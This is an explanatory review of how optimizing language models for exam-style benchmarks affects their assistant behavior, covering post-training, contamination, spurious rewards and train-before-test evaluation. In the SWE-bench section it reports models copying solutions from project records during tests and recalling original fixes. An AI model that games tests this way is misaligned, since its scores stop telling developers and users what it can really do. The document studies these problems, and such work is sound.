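# How Optimizing Language Models for Exam-Style Benchmarks Affects Their Everyday Behavior as Assistants

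## How assistants are tuned and how exam-style benchmarks grade them

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that predicts text, which a company has trained further to answer requests. To track progress, developers run the model on exam-style benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The score is the share the model gets right. Scores appear in launch announcements and league tables, and developers also use them to guide their work. John Pavlus wrote in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) that benchmarks are rulers in the sense of both measuring and governing. Benchmark optimization, informally "benchmaxxing", means choosing training data, rewards or model versions because they raise a score. The worry is that it produces assistants that do well in exams but less well with people.

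### Four stages of training

Take the question "How many positive divisors does 36 have?" The answer is 9.

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. After this stage, the model may answer the divisor question, or it may just as easily continue with "How many does 48 have?", because one question tends to follow another on a worksheet. All later training is called post-training and is meant to turn this predictor into an assistant.

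Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. If the question is how many divisors 36 has, a person might write that 36 is 2² × 3² and each exponent can take three values, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 divisors. Training makes the model more likely to produce those words after that question. The model learns to respond to questions with answers, and it also picks up the layout and tone of the examples.

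Preference training starts from several answers to the same question and a judgment of which is better. Raters who see a bare "9" next to a worked solution will mostly pick the worked solution, and training then makes similar answers more likely. Some developers first train a separate model to imitate the raters, then use it to grade new answers. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from rated pairs of answers without the extra model. Neither method checks the arithmetic, so training can favor a fluent solution that reaches the wrong answer, such as 8.

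Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check. The model writes a batch of solutions, and a program checks whether each final answer is 9. Solutions that end in 9 earn a reward and become more likely. Muddled or padded reasoning doesn't change the reward, and "I am not sure" earns nothing. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning to people, without having examples to copy.

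*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the few complete published recipes for post-training, with scores after each stage. Its largest model scored 63.4% on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark after SFT, 59.9% after preference training and 67.3% after RLVR. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model, its win rates after the same stages were 30.4%, 49.8% and 51.4%. In this single training run, preference training made the answers much more appealing to the judge and the mathematics a little worse, while RLVR mainly improved the mathematics.

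### What the graders check

The usual rule is simple. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the handbook of a company that tests models independently, the score over *k* attempts is

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k,

where pᵢ is 1 if attempt *i* is correct and 0 otherwise. This is binary grading. A wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both count 0, which favors guessing.

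On multiple-choice benchmarks, a program searches the model's reply for a letter. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, with ten options each. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options, and developers mostly report results on its hardest 198, called GPQA Diamond. The letter has to be where the program looks for it, so the scores partly measure how well a model follows a template. Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* reproduces a prompt that tells the model twice to finish with the exact phrase "Therefore, the answer is", followed by the letter. He notes that a format mismatch can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

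MATH and AIME don't offer answer choices, but graders still check only the final answer. AIME, an American invitational contest, has 30 problems a year by the count used here. Each answer is a whole number from 000 to 999, so grading only requires comparing two numbers. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions from specialists. Riemer and Peter (2026) cite one about how many paired tendons a certain bone in a hummingbird supports. A second language model judges whether each reply matches the official answer, which can itself be wrong. Lambert cites a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth. The official answer is oganesson, a synthetic element that chemists expect to be a solid.

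SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of short factual questions with one undisputed answer. Its grader marks replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which distinguishes not knowing an answer from getting it wrong. AA-Omniscience, a newer test of the same kind with 3,000 questions, also scores accuracy and guessing separately. A model can rank high on accuracy and still guess often when it does not know the answer, which Artificial Analysis calls its hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy but reports a hallucination rate of 59% for it.

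Several of these exams are now largely solved. On GPQA Diamond, experts with doctorates reach 65%, and skilled non-experts reach 34% even with web access. Claude 2, a model from July 2023, scored 35% according to the research group Epoch AI, while the top entry in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra, scored 96.3%. Lambert finds that most benchmarks top out at 90–95% because of faulty answer keys, so there is little left to gain. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index of leading tests in September, and Vals AI, another tester, has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page for the same reason. Artificial Analysis' current index also omits MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, a table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists GPT-5 at 98% on the hardest level of MATH and GPT-5.2 at 96% on mock AIME problems. Models still have room to improve on Humanity's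 Last Exam, where the best score in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* is 55.5%, by Claude Fable 5 on the text-only questions.

### How a score gets into a model

A score can affect a model when developers use it as the training reward, to choose training data, or to decide which version to release.

Benchmarks influence tuning most directly through the reward. RLVR and exam grading both compare a final answer with a key, so an exam with a key is easy to turn into a training exercise. The Tülu 3 team's RLVR data include sets named after MATH, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit). In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on another open family of models, benchmark results rose along with the training reward. Karpathy argued in a December 2025 essay, *2025 LLM Year in Review*, that benchmarks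 in general are checkable almost by construction and therefore immediately open to RLVR.

Benchmark scores also guide the choice of training data. Lambert and colleagues listed the skills they wanted, attached benchmarks to each, and adjusted the data mix where the model fell short. Many benchmarks come with a separate set of practice questions, and Lambert describes those of MATH and GSM8K as good data that was crucial for a time. Karpathy is more critical of the larger laboratories, writing that their teams inevitably build training environments adjacent to the benchmarks. Teams can do all of this without access to leaked test questions. To avoid fooling itself, the Tülu 3 team developed the model on one group of benchmarks and did not look at its scores on another group, which included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, while it was still making decisions.

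Finally, developers use scores to choose which of the many versions of a model saved during training, called checkpoints, to release. According to Lambert, laboratories base every training decision on benchmark numbers, including this one, and "hillclimb" on about 50 prioritized tests. Selecting by score has an effect even if nobody trains on anything like the exam. Lambert's team found that GPQA scores vary between repeated runs of the same model with a standard deviation of 1.48 points. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good checkpoints once each and releases the one with the highest score. If the noise is independent and roughly normal, the winner will look about 2.3 points better than it is, because the largest of ten such draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Selection inflates the score in this case but changes the assistant's behavior only when the checkpoints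 differ in a way that earns points, such as how readily they guess.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how hard the closed laboratories optimize in these ways. Lambert points out that no laboratory discloses which public benchmarks it held out and which it optimized for. He also says that laboratories still use comparisons by human raters for qualities that benchmarks miss. The benchmarks used to rank models also change. Artificial Analysis now gives a quarter of its index to two question-and-answer tests, AA-Omniscience and a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, and most of the rest to long tasks such as office projects and code changes. In September it doubled the weight of private test sets to 40% to make gaming harder.

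### What people ask for

The best public evidence on everyday requests comes from OpenAI's logs. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, took one message from each and had a language model sort the messages by topic. The table lists the largest topics in mid-2025 with their shares from the paper, and adds a typical request for each and a rough judgment of how exam-like it is.

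| Topic | Share of messages | Typical request | One right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | A workout plan for this user's goals and fitness | No |
| Writing | 24% | Make this email more formal | No |
| Seeking information | 24% | Qualifying times for the Boston Marathon | Usually |
| Multimedia | 7% | Create an image | No |
| Technical help | 5% | A calculation or a piece of code | Often |

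Mathematical calculation, which many benchmarks test, made up 3% of messages over the whole period. Exam skill plausibly helps with more than that, since 10.2% of messages were requests for tutoring or teaching. But about two-thirds of writing requests were for changes to text the user supplied, and these edits have no answer key.

Everyday requests also leave out information, whereas exam questions are complete and stand alone. Chatterji and colleagues illustrate their categories with messages that include a question about what to look for in a health plan. A good reply depends on the user's health, family and budget, which the message doesn't mention, so it may be best to ask about them first. An exam grader would give that reply a zero. Another of their examples reads, in full, "10 more", which makes sense only after an earlier turn in which the user asked for three cultural activities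 to do with teenagers.

These shares describe personal accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which continues the series, warns that its figures probably understate technical work because they leave out business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent. The shares also vary between samples. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) puts writing at 33% and practical guidance at only 15%. Even so, practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the leading uses in OpenAI's 2026 update, *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

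Even for requests with a right answer, an average over single attempts doesn't show whether the assistant gets it right every time, which users care about. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of the same prompt. Most of the remaining errors came from reading images, so the gap is weaker evidence about plain text.

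### The argument in four premises

The case that benchmark optimization harms everyday assistants runs as follows:

1. Exam-style benchmarks reward certain behavior, such as committing to a final answer in the expected form whether or not the model is likely to be right.
2. Developers select for those scores, through the reward, the training data or the choice of version.
3. The selected behavior carries over to ordinary use, where there is no answer key.
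4. There it makes the assistant worse for the people who use it.

The argument needs all four premises. Grading rules and developers' own accounts strongly support premises 1 and 2. Premises 3 and 4 are causal claims. Evidence for premise 3 must show that pursuing the score changed the model's behavior, and evidence for premise 4 must show that this change does harm. Two common complaints about benchmarks are not enough to establish either premise. Leaked questions may inflate a model's score without changing how it responds to users, and a score may fail to predict usefulness simply because the exam covers things that few people ask about.

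## Contamination from questions the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains a benchmark's questions or answers, or close copies of them. It can happen by accident because developers collect text in bulk from the web, which contains the benchmarks and many people's solutions to them.

Contamination varies in degree. One GSM8K question asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week (the answer is 624). The most obvious case is an exact copy of this question in the training data. A paraphrase might have Maria writing to her two cousins instead. A translation puts the same problem into another language, and a synthetic variant, perhaps generated by a language model, might make the letters four pages long. Training data can also contain the answer without the question, such as a forum comment that works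 out 3 × 2 × 2 × 52. The further a text is from the original, the more it resembles legitimate practice on a type of question.

### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for test questions. Developers look for runs of words that a training document shares with a test question, and delete documents with too much overlap. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, warn that removing exact copies can leave paraphrases, solution fragments and synthetic variants behind. To help catch these, some developers also compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, but they have to decide how similar is too similar. Outsiders can rarely run either check because most companies keep their training data private.

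Finding a test question in a model's training data doesn't prove that it raised the model's score. The developers of Llemma, an open mathematics model, found a few GSM8K questions in their training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested Llemma on new questions of the same kind, and its score hardly fell.

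### Writing the exam again

GSM1k is a set of new questions that the data company Scale AI made to imitate GSM8K. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded those where the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 passed this and later checks. When people had to pick out the one new problem among five, they were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new test was no harder.

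The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points. An earlier version of the paper reported 13 points, a figure that *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) still cites. Models in the Phi and Mistral families lost points at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both tests. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, which shows that a model with an inflated score can do more than recite.

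A parallel test measures inflation without identifying its cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. This probability had only a modest rank correlation (0.36) with the drop in score. A version of Mistral trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics had one of the most inflated scores, yet it assigned the GSM8K text a relatively low probability. The team suggests that some developers inflated their scores without leaked test questions, by collecting training data similar to the benchmark or choosing checkpoints by their GSM8K scores.

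New tests can also end up in training data. To test closed models, Scale AI had to send GSM1k to the companies' servers, so it kept some problems in reserve in case the rest leaked. Cruz and Aji propose that organizers keep an exam sealed until developers have submitted their final models, then publish it. Nobody could train on the questions beforehand, and others could still check the results.

### Completing a truncated question

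Another test needs only the finished model. Researchers show it the beginning of a benchmark question and see whether it produces the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba that researchers often use in RLVR experiments. The paper focuses on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

One of these problems asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. Qwen2.5-7B was given only the first 40% of the question, which ends before 2²⁴ appears. It wrote out the rest word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued with a different question about divisors. The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question exactly when given the first 60%.

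| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose questions appeared after the model's release, it scored 2%. The model had probably trained on the MATH-500 questions, since it could hardly have answered half of them from incomplete text otherwise.

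A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a model is uncontaminated, because training on a paraphrase or the answer alone could raise the score without teaching the exact wording. Some endings are easy to guess. When shown 80% of each question, even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500, though it may have seen some of those questions too.

The two AIME rows illustrate a check by date, which compares questions from before and after a model's training data ends. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. Researchers can also compare ordinary scores by date, but a drop may only mean that the later exam was harder, and with 30 questions a year, a few lucky guesses can noticeably change a score. Using newer questions also offers little protection when a model can search the web during the test. Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, cites work by Han and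 colleagues in which some models' scores fell by 15% after the researchers blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted some of the test data.

### Random rewards that raise scores

The contamination of MATH-500 complicates a strange result about RLVR. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a separate set of mathematics problems, but rewarded answers by coin flip instead of checking them. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers and 24.1 from rewarding answers that matched a wrong key. Random rewards generally left the scores of Llama and OLMo models unchanged or lowered them.

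A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so any improvement must come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues trace the improvement to how GRPO, the training algorithm they used, limits how far an update can move the probability of a word, for example to within 20% of its old value. Random rewards push probabilities up as often as down, but the limits can make the increases outweigh the decreases. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a word with probability 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly cancel. For a word with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit applies, so the word tends to become more likely. On this account, random rewards strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

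The two teams disagree about how training improved the model's scores. Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of reasoning in Python code that it can't run. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterward, and 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Wu and colleagues argue that training mainly helped the model retrieve memorized answers. They generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in its training data. Performance on these problems improved steadily with correct rewards, did not improve reliably with random rewards, and collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded.

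That experiment supports the contamination account, but the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways too. They are long calculations with decimal answers, and the team had to give partial credit for near misses to make training work. The same team also found that the untrained model did much worse on MATH-500 when questions came in the official chat format. Much of its apparent improvement during training brought it back to the level it had already reached without that format, which suggests that contamination doesn't explain the whole gain.

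Results on exams from different years also suggest contamination. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which came out after the model's training cutoff, rewards other than those for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The evidence on Minerva Math is mixed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported one of the largest jumps under uninformative rewards on this benchmark and treated it as contaminated, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of its questions. Either the completion test missed the contamination or something other than memory raised the score.

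Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that contamination can't be the whole explanation, because they obtained gains from random rewards with Llama and QwQ models too. They also dispute the account based on GRPO's limits, which in their analysis make a model's answers less varied but don't teach it anything useful. Some doubt remains because their experiments focus mainly on MATH-500. They note that Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gain from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation.

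The completion test leaves little doubt that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500. This probably explains part of the gain from random rewards, but whether it explains the rest is unproven. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues added to their abstract that gains from random rewards on Qwen models do not reflect real improvements in ability, a practical lesson that all sides can accept.

### Looking for models that improve under noise

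Song and colleagues tried to detect subtler leaks by garbling the questions. In their control condition, one copy of a model relays a multiple-choice question as faithfully as it can to a second copy, which answers without seeing the original. In the noisy conditions, one to nine copies each delete parts of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy sees all their versions together. The researchers reasoned that if the benchmark is clean, the model should not consistently score higher in the noisy conditions than in the control. If it does, the fragments may be helping it recall leaked material.

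The team tested 12 models on 100 questions. Five models beat their control score with one noisy copy, and 10 did with eight copies. Across all models, changes from wrong to right answers rose from 112 with one noisy copy to 180 with nine, while changes from right to wrong fell from 150 to 116.

There are simpler explanations than memory. Nine garbled versions of a question can together contain more of it than one careless summary, and the appendix suggests that some questions were relayed badly. Qwen3.5-35B answered only 16% correctly in the control condition, and it and Qwen3.5-122B scored zero in eight of their noisy settings. A model guessing at random would get some of the 100 questions right, so the zeros look like a technical failure. The same kind of failure may have lowered the control scores.

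The results also depend on chance, because the team compared all nine noisy settings for each model with a single control score. One unusually low control score can make every setting look suspicious. Qwen3-Next-80B beat its control all nine times, but never by more than 7 questions. The method is weak evidence of contamination, and would be more convincing if it found no such gains on a benchmark that the models could not have seen.

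### Cheating on purpose

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) tested how far memorization alone can raise a score. They trained small, older models with fewer than 250 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the test questions of HELM-lite, a public suite of ten tests that includes MMLU, GSM8K and MATH.

A model with 69 million parameters, trained on nine of the ten tests, beat the best public leaderboard score on all nine. It scored 98.0% on GSM8K, where the leader in May 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 95.6%. On the tenth test, OpenBookQA, it scored zero, while the leader had 97.2%. When trained only on MMLU, the same model scored 89.7% on that test and below 3% on each of the others.

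The team designed this as a worst case, with up to 100 passes over the same questions. It shows that a model can score well on a test without any of the ability the test is meant to measure, but it doesn't measure how much contamination inflates the scores of real assistants. The near-zero results on other tests aren't evidence that contamination destroyed any skills, since models this small would probably have failed those tests anyway.

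### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Contamination also affects tests of practical work. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and the grader runs tests that the model can't see. Because the projects are public, a model can train on the original fix, the discussion around it and the release notes without seeing the benchmark.

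OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons for no longer reporting the score. The first is faulty grading. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the task never mentioned, such as the name of a new function.

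The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task to see what they could recall. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini produced the exact code change from only a task's identification number. Because GPT-5 could see the solutions while asking, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest cases.

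The two problems make each other worse. If a hidden test requires an unstated detail, a model that has seen the original fix can pass where an equally skilled programmer who hasn't seen it would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the test required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training. The probes prove exposure, but they don't measure how many points it added to any model's score.

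OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, in which its probes found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It retracted the recommendation less than five months later, on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken too. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Those models found the answers during the test, so cleaning the training data would not prevent this.

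### Does contamination change behavior?

A model that has memorized the answer to the question about 2²⁴ will give that answer when asked the question, but few users will ever ask it. There is little evidence that contamination changes a model's behavior beyond this.

Yan and colleagues come closest to measuring a side effect. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for wrong answers and tracked its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. As training went on, the answers to MATH-500 questions became more probable to the model, while the full text, including the questions, became less probable. The team interprets the decline as a side effect of a shortcut from question to stored answer. But the full text also became less probable to Llama and OLMo models, which showed no sign of having memorized the benchmark, so the rewards for wrong answers are the more likely cause.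 Perplexity on mathematics problems is also weak evidence of how a model would edit an email.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that memorized answers are fairly separate from a model's other abilities. Yan and colleagues could raise or lower scores on the contaminated benchmarks by turning the activity of certain internal units up or down, and they report that general reasoning stayed intact. Wu and colleagues compared the wording of a model's answers before and after training with random rewards. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap was 0.60 for MATH-500 and 0.25 for the shorter of their new arithmetic problems. The answers changed less on MATH-500, which the model had memorized, even though its score there jumped.

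The clearest change in behavior in this research is that the model more often writes Python code it can't run. This shows that post-training can amplify a habit even when the reward carries no information, which is relevant to premise 3. But leaked questions may not have caused the change, and the researchers measured it only on mathematics problems.

Contamination could still do harm indirectly, because a developer who uses a leaked test to choose between checkpoints may release the one that is best at recalling answers it has already seen instead of a more helpful one. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. Hasan and colleagues state that they didn't measure their cheating models' calibration, bias or toxicity.

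A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train one copy of an assistant on leaked test questions and another on the same amount of similar material that isn't in the test. They could then compare how the two copies edit emails, give advice and respond to questions they can't answer. None of the studies above made that comparison.

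## Training on the test task

A developer can raise a benchmark score without training on any of the benchmark's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) coined the term "training on the test task" for any training that uses knowledge of the kind of question in a benchmark, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not treat it as cheating. It includes deliberately giving a model practice on similar questions, as well as indirect methods such as using benchmark results to choose the mix of pretraining data, which the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did.

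Practice on a question type changes a model more broadly than exposure to a leaked question, because it helps with every question of that type, including new ones, rather than just the leaked one. Two checks help distinguish these effects. If a gain disappears on newly written questions in the same format, the model has probably memorized answers. If the gain persists on new questions but disappears when researchers ask for the same facts in another format, the model has learned the format. A gain that persists in both checks looks like real knowledge or skill.

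Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions that come from other exams and do not appear in MMLU. The model learns to answer with one of the listed letters, and it may also lose the bias toward option A that is common in small models. This is training on the test task without contamination, although the model may also learn some facts from the questions. Actual training data is often harder to classify than this example.

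Synthetic olympiad problems are harder to classify. A language model can write thousands of contest problems with whole-number answers, like those of AIME. Training on them is practice if the language model invented the problems, but it contaminates the test if they are close copies, such as real AIME problems with the numbers changed. A model that trains on either kind probably learns some mathematics too.

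Developers also rewrite ordinary web text as questions and answers, as Stability AI did with part of StableLM 2's pretraining data. An article about Boston might become "When did the first Boston Marathon take place?", followed by the answer. This keeps the facts but makes the text more like an exam. It also makes the text more like what users type, since about a quarter of ChatGPT messages are requests for information. Developers could use the same data to prepare a model for exams or for users, so outsiders can't infer their motive from it.

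### Comparing models after equal practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined how much of the progress on MMLU and GSM8K came from training on the test task. They collected 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, that had been pretrained but had no declared post-training. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began reporting practices such as mixing example instructions into pretraining data.

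Newer models often train on more data, so a fair comparison has to hold computing effort constant. The team estimated each model's pretraining compute from its size and the amount of text it had read, then fitted the equation

score = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N,

where r is the score from random guessing, C is compute, c is the point at which scores rise above guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is θ, the lead of newer models over older ones at equal compute. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

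Next, the team fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The gap then shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models gained much more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already had some.

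To check this explanation, the researchers recreated the gap by training a copy of each of several older models on the test task. The trained copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After further training on the task for both groups, the gap fell to 0.6 points.

They also changed the format of the questions. In a "cloze" test, researchers give the model the question without a list of options. They compute the probability the model assigns to the text of each possible answer and count the most probable one as its choice. The table shows how the format affected the gap between newer and older models of equal compute.

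| Benchmark | Gap in cloze format | Gap in multiple-choice format | Multiple-choice gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Only the gaps in the multiple-choice column are statistically significant. Leaked MMLU questions can't easily explain why the newer models gain a lead on ARC and HellaSwag once the questions list answer options. These models were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions but not much more knowledgeable.

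Heavy fine-tuning did not erase all the real differences between models, because pretraining compute predicted scores even better after it than before. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples may teach a model to reason, and not only to recognize the test, and the team had no second format to separate the two effects. The newer models may therefore have had a real advantage in mathematics that fine-tuning gave to the older ones as well.

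The newest of these models date from mid-2024, before RLVR became a standard stage of training. The team reports similar results on five more benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, which are closer to the assistants people use.

Training two models on the same practice questions can reverse their ranking. In an invented example, Model A has never trained on exam questions and scores 52%, while Model B has trained on 50,000 multiple-choice questions from other exams and scores 63%. An evaluator then trains both on the same 100,000 practice questions. Model A rises to 70%, but Model B rises only to 66% because it had little left to learn about the format. Model B does better on such exams as released, but Model A is the better starting point for further training.

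### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models score no better than guessing, and scores rise quickly only above a certain model size. Researchers call such abilities emergent because tests of small models don't predict them. On MMLU, older models began to beat guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, or 23 times less compute. A simple curve relating score to compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%.

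Much of the apparent jump therefore reflected when models learn to handle multiple-choice questions. Smaller models had learned some of the answers but couldn't give them in the required form. The jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which gives credit for assigning a high probability to the right answer. This is evidence against the earlier suggestion that emergence is an illusion created by all-or-nothing scoring.

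### Train-before-test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that evaluators should let every model train on the test task before evaluation, because they can't reliably detect or forbid such training. This approach, called train-before-test, extends their experiment into a general way of comparing models. They draw an analogy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers of later Games did not ban altitude training.

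In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately on the practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks, then tested each of the resulting 1,464 models on the matching benchmark. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the rankings from two benchmarks agreed, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ordered a pair of models the same way 88% of the time on average, up from 76%.

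Fine-tuning itself could have made the models' results more alike, so agreement alone does not show that the new rankings are right. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after the models were released. For base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), which makes it more likely that the method reveals a difference that already existed.

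The method has practical limits. Fine-tuning a model takes much more compute than running a test, many recent benchmarks have no practice questions, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters. The method measures what the team calls potential, meaning what a model can do after adaptation. Someone who uses a finished assistant gets a model without this extra fine-tuning, so the ordinary score may be more relevant to them.

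### Practice without a training set

Train-before-test works less well for reasoning, because the result depends on which worked solutions the model imitates. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections of worked solutions. The model's MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. AIME also has no official practice set to train on.

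Wang and Heckel replace the practice set with reinforcement learning on the test itself, in two stages. First, the model repeatedly attempts a single question with a known answer and earns a reward when it is right, which teaches it the kind of reply the test requires. Then it trains on the benchmark's questions without the answers. It writes 32 solutions to each question, and the solutions that reach the most common final answer earn a reward. If 20 of them end in 9, those 20 are rewarded whether or not 9 is correct.

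The first stage can be essential. On a set of clinical cases, a model that skipped it and trained directly with majority voting learned to give appendicitis as the diagnosis in 99.93% of its replies, which earned the reward because they agreed with each other.

To check whether training on the test questions amounts to contamination, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models had not just adapted to the questions they practiced on. The choice of example in the first stage also barely affected the result. In a trial on GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on a practice set.

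The main result concerns mathematics models that other teams built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT or RLVR. Their published scores averaged 27 points higher than the original model's, but the difference nearly vanished after all of them had gone through the two stages. Versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task.

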